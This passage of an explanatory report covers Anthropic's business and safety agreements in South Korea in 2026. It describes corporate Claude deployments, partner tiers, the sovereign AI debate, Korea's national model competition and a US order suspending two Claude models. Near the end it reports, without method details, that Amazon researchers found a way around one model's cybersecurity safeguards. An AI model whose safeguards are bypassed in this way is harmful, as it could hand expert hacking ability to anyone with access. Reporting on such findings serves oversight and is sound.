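| Anthropic | Science ministry | June 2026 | Evaluation of models and agents, Korean-language tests, cyber threats |

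The two June agreements overlap heavily. OpenAI and the institute will exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and Korean society, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). The institute will use its own Korean test data in joint evaluations of OpenAI's models for safety and hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. These plans are somewhat more specific than anything public about the Anthropic tests. The Anthropic memorandum is broader because it covers cyber threats, which the ministry was discussing with OpenAI separately. OpenAI's agreement is with the institute itself and Anthropic's is with the ministry above it, but the institute does the safety work in both cases.

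Korea was the fourth country whose safety institute reached such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. The ministry's April agreement with Google DeepMind gave the institute a basis for discussing safety frameworks and testing methods with a third developer. ZDNet Korea reported that month that Google would open an AI campus in Korea, which is more than Anthropic has offered.

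Nvidia's role is different because it mainly sells the processors that AI runs on. 김 describes Nvidia as the government's partner for infrastructure, OpenAI as a developer of leading models, DeepMind as a source of research expertise and Anthropic as the company that emphasises safety. When President Lee met Nvidia's chief executive in July, he asked for a bigger role in Korea's plans for chip production and AI data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs* (2026).

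The government has sought similar help from each leading developer rather than choosing Anthropic over its rivals. This is sensible, because the government wants to test all their models and cannot be sure of keeping access to any one of them. It has also begun planning its own AI model for cybersecurity, which the Korean press calls "K-Mythos".

### Claude for sixty researchers

In its opening announcement, Anthropic offered Claude access to up to 60 researchers from the National AI Research Lab. This offer appears to be separate from the memorandum. Anthropic intends to support research on AI safety, model evaluation, alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend), robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) and "broader frontier AI research".

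The offer is modest. Anthropic did not say how long the access would last, which models it would include or how much use it would allow. At the rate the average Korean card customer paid Anthropic in October, Claude for 60 people would cost around 115 million won a year, although researchers who run large experiments could use much more. Access to Claude also lets researchers study how it answers, but does not by itself let them examine its inner workings, which some alignment research requires.

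### Few visible results since June

Neither side appears to have published a joint evaluation or threat report, or announced a joint exercise, since signing the memorandum. In late July, Amodei still described testing under the ministry's agreements as yet to come. KISA has set up a division for the AI security industry and a centre for managing software flaws, but in 방's report of the October audit, the agency's head named nothing KISA had found through Glasswing.

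Some work may have gone unpublished, since defenders have good reason to keep flaws secret until they have fixed them, and successful cooperation on threats may leave little for the public to see. Safety evaluations are easier to publish. Kim said in June that the institute would release as much as possible from future tests unless the company refused, and that it might conceal some models' names if asked. Anthropic could therefore keep an unfavourable result out of public view, or at least keep its name off it.

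Early warning would solve only part of Korea's problem, as events in October showed. On 22 October, the government raised its cyber alert to the second of four levels after two critical flaws were found in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. Korea Pro's *South Korea raises alert over global PHP flaw* (2026) reported that critics at a parliamentary audit called the response too slow. The next day, the lawmaker Han Jun-ho asked KISA's head how many public systems ran vulnerable versions and how many had installed the fix.

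He did not know, but he believed that most public bodies did not use PHP, and said that Korean rules did not allow KISA to scan their systems to find out, according to 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] KISA "PHP 취약 버전 사용 현황, 아직 파악 못 해"*. A few days' notice from Anthropic or anyone else would be of limited use to an agency that cannot check which public systems need protecting. Bae promised to draw up measures across all ministries and report them to the National Assembly.

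## Why Korean companies buy Claude, and how it is sold to them

Korean companies mostly wanted help with programming and office work from Anthropic, while Korean officials wanted warnings and safety tests. By autumn 2026, several of the largest companies had given Claude to thousands of employees. Two of the biggest buyers, LG CNS and Samsung SDS, also sell Claude to other companies, so their enthusiasm for it is partly commercial.

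### Naver, Nexon and Hanwha Solutions

According to Anthropic, Naver gave Claude Code to its thousands of engineers shortly before the Seoul office opened, to diversify their coding tools and get more done. "Diversify" suggests the engineers kept their other tools. Nam called this the largest corporate deployment in Asia, while 이, who covered the same press conference, called it one of the largest. Neither reporter gave a number of users, so the second description is safer.

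Engineers at Nexon, an online games company, use Claude Code to write, review and release code for games that run continuously. These games need frequent changes while people are playing them, so fast programming is valuable. Careful review matters just as much, because a faulty update reaches paying players immediately.

Hanwha Solutions, which makes chemicals and solar equipment, buys Claude through Amazon's cloud for employees in several countries, partly because it requires its data to stay within particular regions.

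### LG CNS and Samsung SDS

LG CNS and Samsung SDS are systems integrators, firms that build and run computer systems for other companies. Each belongs to one of Korea's largest business groups.

LG CNS signed a contract for Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations, on 9 June 2026. 한 (2026) explained in *LG CNS, 챗GPT 이어 클로드도 품는다…기업 AX 확대 가속* that any company in LG Group can use Claude under this contract. LG CNS began with its own staff, thousands of whom use Claude to develop software and work on clients' systems. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO* that LG CNS had extended Claude to other LG companies and outside clients by November, but gave no numbers.

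LG CNS had already partnered with OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Enterprise. 한 described Claude's attractions as its reasoning, security, handling of long documents and usefulness for building agents that connect to a company's internal systems. Kim Tae-hoon, who runs LG CNS's AI and cloud business, said the company would combine its own experience with Anthropic's technology to help Korean corporate customers adopt AI.

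Samsung SDS announced the largest Korean deployment with a published figure. In July 2026 it signed a strategic partnership with Anthropic and said it was providing Claude Enterprise to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies. It had first tried Claude with its own staff, under its "Client Zero" policy of using new technology internally before selling it.

Samsung's deployment to 70,000 people is large for Korea, but some foreign deployments are much bigger. Cognizant, an American IT services company, had by then given Claude to roughly 350,000 people. The Samsung figure counts people who can use Claude, some of whom may rarely open it.

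### Startups that build on Claude

Some startups buy Claude for a different reason, to build it into their own products. Channel Corp uses it to power Channel Talk, a service that answers customers' enquiries and analyses sales data. More than 230,000 companies in Korea, Japan and the United States use Channel Talk. They are Channel Corp's customers, and some may not know that the service uses Claude.

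WRTN, which offers AI services, and Law&Company, a legal technology firm, had worked with Claude for years before Anthropic opened its office. Financial News' *Anthropic Strengthens Domestic Partner Channel Sales* (2026) also lists SK Telecom among the companies building services on Claude. For these companies, Claude is more a component of their products than an office tool. If Claude gets worse, their products do too, and if its price rises, they have to charge more or accept a smaller profit.

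Good Neighbors Korea is the only children's charity among the customers Anthropic presented in June. It is introducing Claude to analyse the results of its programmes, look up social welfare law and reduce paperwork, and expects this to give staff more time for work with children.

### Plenty of users, no measured gains

The 2026 announcements of the large deployments contain productivity aims but no figures. Naver's engineers use Claude Code "to maximise" their productivity, and Good Neighbors "expects" to save time.

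Samsung SDS came closest to publishing results. In the first weeks, its employees exchanged more than a million messages with Claude, and nearly half of the active users took up Claude Code. The company did not say how many active users there were or exactly how many weeks the count covered, so the figures don't show how much a typical employee used Claude. A high message count could mean that employees found Claude helpful or that they had to ask again after wrong answers.

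To measure a gain, a company would have to compare similar work done with and without Claude, including the time people spend correcting mistakes, and then subtract the cost. LG CNS is introducing Claude in stages, so it could compare teams that have Claude with teams still waiting for it, provided it did not give Claude to its best teams first. Naver has given Claude Code to all its engineers, so it would have to rely mainly on comparing their work before and after.

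The gains may be real even though no figures have been published, since companies often keep such numbers private. Koreans' rapidly growing card payments to Anthropic also suggest that many customers think Claude is worth the money. But the integrators want to sell Claude to others, which gives them a reason to publish good results, and so far they have published only usage figures.

### Four ways to buy

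Suppose a Korean insurer wants Claude to read claims and draft replies. It could buy directly from Anthropic and have its own programmers connect Claude to its claims system. It could buy from a reseller, a Korean firm that sells Claude under contract and can typically invoice in won and provide support in Korean. If the insurer has few programmers, it could hire a systems integrator to build and run the system. If it already uses Amazon's cloud, it could turn on Claude there and pay for it through its cloud bill.

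The table shows the usual division of responsibilities. Individual contracts can differ.

| Route | Who signs with the customer | Who bills | Who helps first | Korean example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | LG CNS's contract for Claude Enterprise |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller | The reseller | Saltware, reportedly |
| Systems integrator | The integrator, for the project and often for Claude too | The integrator, for whatever it supplies | The integrator | Samsung SDS, for other Samsung companies |
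| Cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | Hanwha Solutions, through Amazon |

Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several developers, and Google sells it through a similar service, Vertex AI. Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test* reported in June that Anthropic planned to add Microsoft's Azure for Korean customers.

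The routes can overlap. Samsung SDS was already authorised to resell Claude through Bedrock before it became a formal partner (Jung, 2026, *Samsung SDS becomes Anthropic’s first Korean Select partner*). A customer who buys this way depends on Anthropic to make the model, Amazon to run it, and Samsung SDS to sell and support it. If the insurer's system stops working, the fault could lie with any of them or with the insurer's own software. The advantage of an integrator is that the customer can call one company, which then has to find out where the fault lies.

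### Why the groups' own integrators matter

Most of Korea's large business groups have their own IT company. Samsung SDS and LG CNS grew by running computer systems for the other companies in their groups, and they know those systems, the security rules and the people who approve purchases. A foreign supplier that persuades one of these IT companies can reach dozens of large companies through a single negotiation, as Anthropic did with LG. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to approach the companies in a group separately and would still need the group's IT company to help connect Claude to their systems.

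The integrators are also looking for customers outside their groups. *계열사 넘어 해외로···삼성SDS·LG CNS, AI로 고객 넓힌다* (박, October 2026) reported that Samsung SDS's cloud sales to customers outside the group were growing quickly and that LG CNS was working with the Japanese telecoms company KDDI on AI projects in Asia-Pacific. Claude gives both integrators a new product to sell, and a deployment inside the group serves as a demonstration. Samsung SDS intends to use its experience to win customers in government, finance, manufacturing and logistics.

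Selling through integrators helps Anthropic grow quickly with a small Seoul team, but it gives the integrators a lot of power, because one that manages a customer's whole system can later recommend a different model. Integrators also profit when others buy Claude, so their praise for it warrants a little caution.

### No exclusive partners

At the opening press conference, KiYoung Choi, Anthropic's head in Korea, ruled out giving any integrator exclusive rights. According to 이, Choi argued that technology companies used to appoint particular firms as their sales channel or grant them exclusive rights, but that with AI, what matters is how quickly a partner can produce business results. The Edaily reporter Shin, in *Anthropic*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic had introduced LG CNS because the firm "moved quickly and demonstrated results". Anthropic would choose the best partner for each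 project together with the customer.

The policy lets Anthropic avoid depending on one Korean group and leaves the integrators free to sell models from Anthropic's rivals. It probably makes little difference within the groups, because a Samsung company is unlikely to ask LG CNS to install Claude even if Anthropic's contracts allow it. The partners are more likely to compete for companies that belong to neither group, such as banks.

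Anthropic was less clear about resellers. Korean media later reported that it had chosen six in late 2025, including LG CNS, Samsung SDS, NDS and Saltware, though the number comes from unnamed industry sources. When reporters asked about resellers in June 2026, the company had nothing to announce, and Chris Ciauri, its international head, said only that a reseller model might be possible in future. One explanation, which Anthropic has not confirmed, is that the six were authorised to resell Claude through Amazon's cloud, as Samsung SDS was, while Ciauri was talking about Anthropic's own subscriptions.

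### How the partner tiers work

Anthropic uses its Claude Partner Network to rank the firms that install Claude for customers. It launched the network in March 2026 with $100 million for training, technical support and shared marketing. By June, more than 40,000 firms worldwide had applied. That month, Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) set out three tiers above the entry level, Registered.

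| Tier | Certified staff | Customers using Claude in production | Public customer stories | Korean firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 | Samsung SDS |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | LG CNS |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 | none announced |

The numbers are minimums. "In production" means the customer relies on the system for real work, so a trial does not count. Certified staff must have passed Anthropic's exams and used Claude in the past 90 days. Global Premier partners also need a joint business plan with named executives from both sides.

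Samsung SDS announced on 15 September that it had become the first Korean firm in the Select tier. LG CNS became the first in the higher Preferred tier on 5 October, according to 정, just after a special review that Anthropic had scheduled for 1 October. Samsung SDS's next scheduled chance of promotion is on 1 January 2027. It is already training what it calls applied AI engineers, who design, install and run Claude systems for customers. This should help it win promotion if they also pass Anthropic's exams.

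The tiers reflect a firm's experience with Claude, not how well a customer's system works or how much money it saves. They are also weak evidence of a firm's success outside its own group. If other LG companies count as customers, LG CNS could have met much of the requirement for 15 without winning any outside business.

A firm's tier is separate from the right to resell Claude and does not come with an exclusive territory. Anthropic separately rewards firms that bring in new business, whatever their tier, so a small consultancy that installs Claude very well can rise through the tiers without finding Anthropic any new customers.

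### Price

Anthropic's customers in Korea who pay by card already spend much more each than OpenAI's do. For a company that processes thousands of documents a day, the cost depends heavily on which model it uses.

Noh Kyung-hoon, who leads Amazon Web Services' finance and public-sector business in Korea, addressed the worry about cost at a forum in August. 김 (2026), in *[현장] 앤트로픽 "AWS 서울 리전에 최신 모델 투입…韓 금융 서비스 개발*, reported that he advised companies to use a cheaper model for simple tasks and the most capable one for complicated reviews and analysis. If the cheaper model cost a fifth as much and could handle 70% of the work, a company that had used the expensive model for everything would cut its bill by 56%.

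This advice is sensible for systems a company builds itself, because its programmers can decide which model handles each step. It helps less where employees choose the model themselves. Noh was also describing the choice customers would have once Anthropic's newer models reached Amazon's Seoul data centres, so a company that had to keep its data in Korea could not yet follow his advice.

### Relying on one supplier

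Korean buyers' dependence on Anthropic became an immediate worry when two models were suspended days before the Seoul office opened. At the press conference, reporters asked Ciauri whether US export controls made Anthropic a riskier supplier than its competitors. He replied that the case was very limited, that the same thing could happen to any company, and that he did not expect the controls to last indefinitely.

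His second point defends Anthropic well against OpenAI or Google, which are also American, but it is much less reassuring to a Korean company deciding how far to rely on American models.

The integrators take a more practical approach and use several suppliers. LG CNS runs Claude alongside other models and ChatEXAONE, a chatbot from LG's AI laboratory. Samsung SDS said in September that it would expand its work with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung SDS to expand partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic to drive AI transformation* (2026).

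This works well for general office tasks, since an employee who loses access to Claude can ask another chatbot to summarise a report. It is harder for a finished product or an automated system, because programmers write and test instructions for a particular model, and a replacement may behave differently. A company like Channel Corp would have to test its service again before switching. A contract with a second supplier shortens the interruption, but only a company that has already tested the second model can switch quickly.

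### Competing with one's own partners

Anthropic sells Claude directly to large companies and also asks partners to sell it to them. An integrator might spend months persuading a manufacturer to try Claude, only for Anthropic's own sales staff to offer the manufacturer a contract. Partners who expect this will hesitate to tell Anthropic about promising customers. The customer may also receive two different offers for the same product and not know who will support it.

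Anthropic's main remedy is deal registration. A partner reports a potential customer to Anthropic, which checks the claim and can then protect the partner's interest in the sale. This protection does not depend on the partner's tier in the partner programme. Anthropic's Seoul sales staff and its partners are also supposed to pursue some customers together under joint business plans that they review every quarter.

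Whether this works in Korea will depend on the channel manager Anthropic was trying to hire in August. The manager is supposed to settle such conflicts, but the job also has sales targets, which give the manager a reason to keep partners happy. Anthropic's direct sales staff may have their own targets for the same customers.

According to 이, Anthropic told applicants in the job advertisement that the methods it developed with its first Korean partners would influence how it ran the programme in other countries. This gives LG CNS and Samsung SDS an opportunity to shape the rules early, but it also means their customers are buying through a sales system that Anthropic is still building.

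## The case against depending on a foreign AI company

Korean companies that buy Claude mostly protect themselves by keeping a second supplier, often another American one. Supporters of sovereign AI, meaning AI models and computing that a country controls itself, think this is too little protection because the US government has authority over all the American suppliers. The Korean government had been funding domestic models since 2025, and this became much easier to justify in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

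### The argument at its strongest

That month, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued that a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else, Financial News reported. A newspaper editorial, 이 (2026), in *[Editorial] US AI export controls are real*, urged Korea to build its own AI ecosystem at once. The head of Upstage, a Korean AI model startup, wanted the country to become "as self-reliant as we can". The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* noted that his company would gain from such a policy.

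The full argument has four premises:

1. AI is becoming basic infrastructure, like electricity.
2. A foreign government can order a foreign supplier to withdraw it.
3. Buying AI abroad sends money and skills abroad.
4. Models built elsewhere fit Korean language, industry and law less well.

The argument holds even if Korean models are weaker than Claude, as long as a model Korea controls would be worth more in an emergency than a better one it has lost access to.

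### How far AI is infrastructure

Companies on both sides describe AI this way. SK Telecom (2025) presented its A.X K1 model as part of future "national AI infrastructure", and OpenAI (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet in its economic blueprint for Korea. Both companies sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

A better test of dependence is what would stop working if Korean companies lost access. If Claude were unavailable for a week, Nexon's programmers would probably work more slowly, but a customer-service product built on Claude might stop answering. Much of Korea's use is still closer to the programmers' case. More of it will resemble the customer-service product as companies give whole tasks to AI agents, so the claim that Korea depends on a foreign AI company is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of 2026.

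Infrastructure also doesn't have to be domestic. Korea imports nearly all its oil and protects itself with reserves and a range of suppliers. It can't stockpile Claude, which runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. But it could keep a reserve of foreign open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to download and run. Once a Korean company has a copy on its own machines, nobody abroad can simply switch it off.

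### Whether a supplier can be ordered to leave

This is the strongest premise because it has already happened. The June order was the first US export control aimed at particular AI models, but the US government had restricted computing before. Ordinary products can exceed old security limits as they improve. Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, recalled in a column that US export law treated Apple's Power Mac G4 as a weapon in 1999 because it exceeded a speed limit dating from the Cold War.

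Still, the order covered only two Claude models. A reasonably good Korean model could replace a suspended one for summarising reports or answering customers' questions. It would be much less useful for finding software flaws at an expert level, which is what Korean officials most wanted from Mythos. The premise is therefore a good reason to have a backup, but a backup would not replace the models that governments are most likely to restrict.

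### Where the money and skills go

Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to be the first customer of Korean AI companies. He argues that some have good technology but struggle to win buyers because they have no sales record (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). Each purchase of a foreign model makes that problem slightly worse.

Koreans' card payments to Anthropic in October alone nearly equaled the government's half-year support for three Korean teams. That support consisted of processors worth about 120 billion won, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

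But building sovereign AI also means spending money abroad. The 2027 budget plan set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 processors in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about four-fifths of what the government intends to spend on a new top-level model. Korea would at least own the processors, whereas it would keep nothing when a Claude subscription ended. However, it would still need American permission to buy the next generation of processors.

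The argument about skills is stronger. An engineer who uses Claude Code every day learns to build software with it, but does not learn to train a large model. People mostly learn that by doing it, and few employers can afford to let them. Lim Jong-in, a security specialist at Korea University, thinks it will be extremely difficult for Korean models to replace the global leaders, but he values the effort as a way to strengthen the domestic industry, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). In his view, the programme could be worth its cost even if it misses its performance target.

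### Language, industry and law

Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, says a sovereign model must be reasonably intelligent and also suit Korea's manufacturing, language, culture and security needs. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) includes his views alongside those of other specialists.

Language is the weakest part of this case, since Claude did so well in Seoul National University's Korean-language test. The argument from manufacturing is stronger. Korean chip plants, shipyards and battery makers have detailed knowledge of their own processes, which they would be reluctant to send to a foreign company. A model trained on that knowledge could be better than Claude at tasks such as spotting faults on a production line. But this is an argument for specialised models, which a company could make by adapting a foreign open-weight model. In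 law, the main questions are who is responsible for a model and where it runs, and training it on more Korean statutes would settle neither.

### How the national model project works

The government's main response is the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt for particular uses. The science ministry gives competing teams processors and data, evaluates their models in stages and eliminates the weakest.

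The aim, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models from the previous six months. A team must therefore improve as fast as the leaders to keep its relative position. After three evaluations, the ministry will choose two finalists, which it originally planned to support until the end of 2027.

Five teams started in August 2025: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and a consortium led by NC AI. The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG scored highest on the benchmarks, with 33.6 points out of 40. The ministry eliminated NC AI because its score was too low. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified its model as not independent enough because it contained an image-processing component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba.

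The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it held another competition for the empty place. Motif Technologies, a small startup, won it.

### Why the top scorer went out

In the second evaluation, which ended in August, benchmarks counted for 40 points, ten outside experts for 35 and users for 25. Of the benchmark points, 25 were for the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index combines nine tests of abilities such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. The other 15 points were for a Korean public agency's tests, which cover the Korean language, mathematics and safety, among other things. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public.

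| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Ministry's total out of 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X-K2 | 35 | 70.6 | Continued |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 | Continued |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 | Continued |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

Motif won the index by ten points but finished last. Converting the index to a 25-point scale reduced its lead over Upstage to about 2.5 points. Motif's benchmark total was 2.1 points above the four-team average, but its scores were 1.7 below average with experts and 3.5 below with users, based on the breakdown in Han (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported that SK Telecom scored highest with the startup heads and in the Korean agency's tests, while LG scored highest with the experts and the public.

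Motif appealed, but in October only the other three teams were still in the competition. Some people in the industry suspected that teams could raise their index scores by training for the tests. An American data company had reportedly offered to help participants do this. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Critics replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not how a team trained it, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. None of this shows that Motif did anything improper.

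Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, warned that giving a foreign index more than 20% to 30% of the marks would direct the national budget towards scoring well on it. That is a fair concern for a project about independence. The ministry's choice makes sense if it wants a model that Koreans will use, but is harder to defend if it wants one that reaches 95% of the performance of the world's best. The ministry eliminated the team that came closest to that target on the only international test.

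The third evaluation period began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January, and the two finalists are due in mid-February. The ministry plans to adjust the criteria as the technology changes, particularly in agents, reasoning and coding. It has reason to do so, since Bae acknowledged in August that developers still found the Korean models lacking (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

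### From 1,000 processors to 10,000

Each remaining team gets about 1,000 processors. Companies and experts told the ministry that spreading resources among rivals this way would not close the gap with the leaders, so the ministry is adding a separate programme called Frontier AI. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reported that the new programme would provide at least 10,000 processors.

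On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI, including about 4.6 trillion won for the processors, data and skilled people needed to start work on a top-level model. (The ministry's earlier figure of 4.7 trillion appears to be the same money, rounded up.) The government had spent roughly 200 billion won on the original project by late September, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The new programme's budget is more than twenty times that amount, not counting private investment, which the government hopes will at least match its own.

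Bae first considered giving the work to the two finalists, but dropped the idea because giving so many processors to particular companies would look like favouritism. The ministry decided to hold an open competition instead. It planned to invite applications in December, two months before choosing the finalists of the existing project. This timing has left the teams unsure how the two programmes fit together.

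The ambition has also changed. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said it was unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, but that Korea could come close to China's best open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). This is more believable than reaching 95% of the level of the world's best models, but its value for money is questionable because Korean companies can already download China's best open models. A Korean equivalent is worth trillions of won only if Koreans distrust the Chinese models, fear that China will stop publishing them, or want the ability to train their successors. All three are reasonable concerns, and the government's case would be stronger if it said how much weight it gives each.

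### How Korean models compare with Claude

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Motif's score is 72% of Claude's. Upstage, the best of the teams still in the competition, scored 57% of Claude's total. A Korean model would need about 62 points to reach 95% of Claude's score.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Korean teams. The Claude model is three months newer, Artificial Analysis may have revised its index in between, and none of the nine tests in the August version was specifically about Korean. A score of 57% does not mean a model can do 57% of the work. But timing is unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide.

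Model size probably explains part of it. According to Kim (2026), in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated*, LG's latest model has 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while leading global models have passed one trillion and are growing toward two or three trillion.

Korea still does well compared with most countries. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the eliminated model as the best open-source model from outside China.

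### Becoming a partner others cannot replace

Three days after the suspension, the American analyst Gregory Allen told an audience at Seoul National University that Korea should focus on "guaranteed access" to the best models rather than on sovereign AI. ZDNet Korea summed up his advice as a call for Korea to become an irreplaceable partner. Lim similarly argued that because no advanced model can run without semiconductors, Korea should use its strength in making them to secure its place as a trusted partner.

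This plan has the advantage of using something Korea already does extremely well. But Korea was already a vital chip supplier in June, and the order applied to it anyway. Withholding chips would also cost Samsung and SK Hynix sales, which their American competitor Micron would be glad to take.

Allen's supporters could fairly answer that Korea had never negotiated a guarantee, so the events of June did not test one. Any such guarantee would have to come from Washington, not Anthropic. Korea would also negotiate better if it had a usable model of its own, because it could wait. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, recommended pursuing both a guarantee and a Korean model, and the government's spending suggests it agrees.

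### Using the best tools and keeping a spare

For companies, the more immediate objection to self-sufficiency is that they need good tools now. A manufacturer that waits until 2028 for a Korean model could fall two years behind competitors that use Claude. If it is worried about Anthropic, it can sign a second contract with OpenAI or Google.

A second contract protects well against a technical failure, a price rise or a dispute with one supplier, but not against an American order that covers all three companies. To guard against such an order, a customer needs a backup that comes from a company outside American control, such as a Korean model, or runs on the customer's own machines, such as a downloaded open-weight model. LG CNS already has ChatEXAONE, so it can buy the best foreign model and still have a backup.

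Smaller companies will find this harder. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association points out that developing and running an AI system is expensive, and wants the government to help small firms use existing services. If that help paid for a Korean backup service, Korean developers would also gain some of the customers Ko says they need.

### Naver on both sides

Naver is the hardest example for supporters of sovereign AI to explain. It trains its own models and competed in the national project, yet by June 2026 it had given Claude Code to its entire engineering unit. Its engineers are well placed to judge a Korean alternative, so if they want Claude, supporters will have difficulty convincing a bank or a shipbuilder that Korean models are good enough.

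Naver's purchase of Claude Code is strong evidence that foreign programming tools are worth having, and it counts against any policy of making Korean companies buy Korean first. But Naver bought it for writing software and can still develop its own models for search and shopping, just as a carmaker can buy foreign machine tools and still design its own cars. Naver would also cope better with a suspension than a startup whose only product runs on Claude, because Naver has its own models and staff.

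Sovereign AI and Claude can coexist, at least at a company as large as Naver, but the arrangement could still weaken Korean AI over time. Engineers who do their daily work with Claude have less reason to use a Korean coding model, find its faults and improve it. Naver has not published how much of its programming relies on Claude Code, or how quickly its engineers could adapt to working without it.

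Naver was disqualified in January over a foreign component, from Alibaba, although it had its own copy and could have kept using it whatever happened abroad, whereas Anthropic can withdraw Claude Code. The ministry's rule was about who had trained the parts of a model. That matters if the aim is to build up Korean skills, but it is a poor guide to what Korea would lose if a foreign supplier left.

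## Can Korean users count on access? The suspension of June 2026

Korean customers suddenly lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals three days after their release, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Mythos 5, which mattered more to the Korean government, did not return to Korea that day, and it is unclear whether the Korean organisations that lost it have got it back.

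### Friday in Washington, Saturday in Seoul

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while only vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme, could use Mythos 5.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was early Saturday morning in Seoul. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

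The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

This limited the damage in Korea. Few companies build an important system around a three-day-old model, and companies using Claude Opus 4.8 could carry on as before. Customers whose software automatically moved to Anthropic's newest model were most at risk. If the order had covered the older models too, it would have interrupted the daily work of thousands of programmers at Naver and LG CNS.

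### How an export control applies to an online service

The June order restricted access to the models, so it applied even if no copy was exported in the usual sense of leaving the United States. When someone in Busan uses Claude, for example, the model can stay on a computer in the United States while only the question and the answer cross the border.

The order also applied to foreigners in the United States. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, called a "deemed export", even on American soil. The order applied to a Korean engineer in a Texas office just as it did to one in Seoul, but not to an American colleague in the same office.

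Many people also use a model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned that companies might have to control automatic requests from internal tools and AI agents as well as direct use. If an American retailer had built Fable 5 into a program that its Korean contractors used to answer customers, the retailer would have had to block or redirect their requests, even if the contractors didn't know that Claude was involved. Anthropic would have found these users especially hard to filter out, because it might see only the retailer's account, not the person behind each request.

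### The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards

Reports gave two reasons for the order, one about Fable 5 and one about SK Telecom. The evidence for the first is much stronger, because Anthropic confirmed the main facts.

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the findings with officials himself.

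The officials had reason to worry. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would be a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, anyone with a subscription might be able to use Mythos-level hacking abilities.

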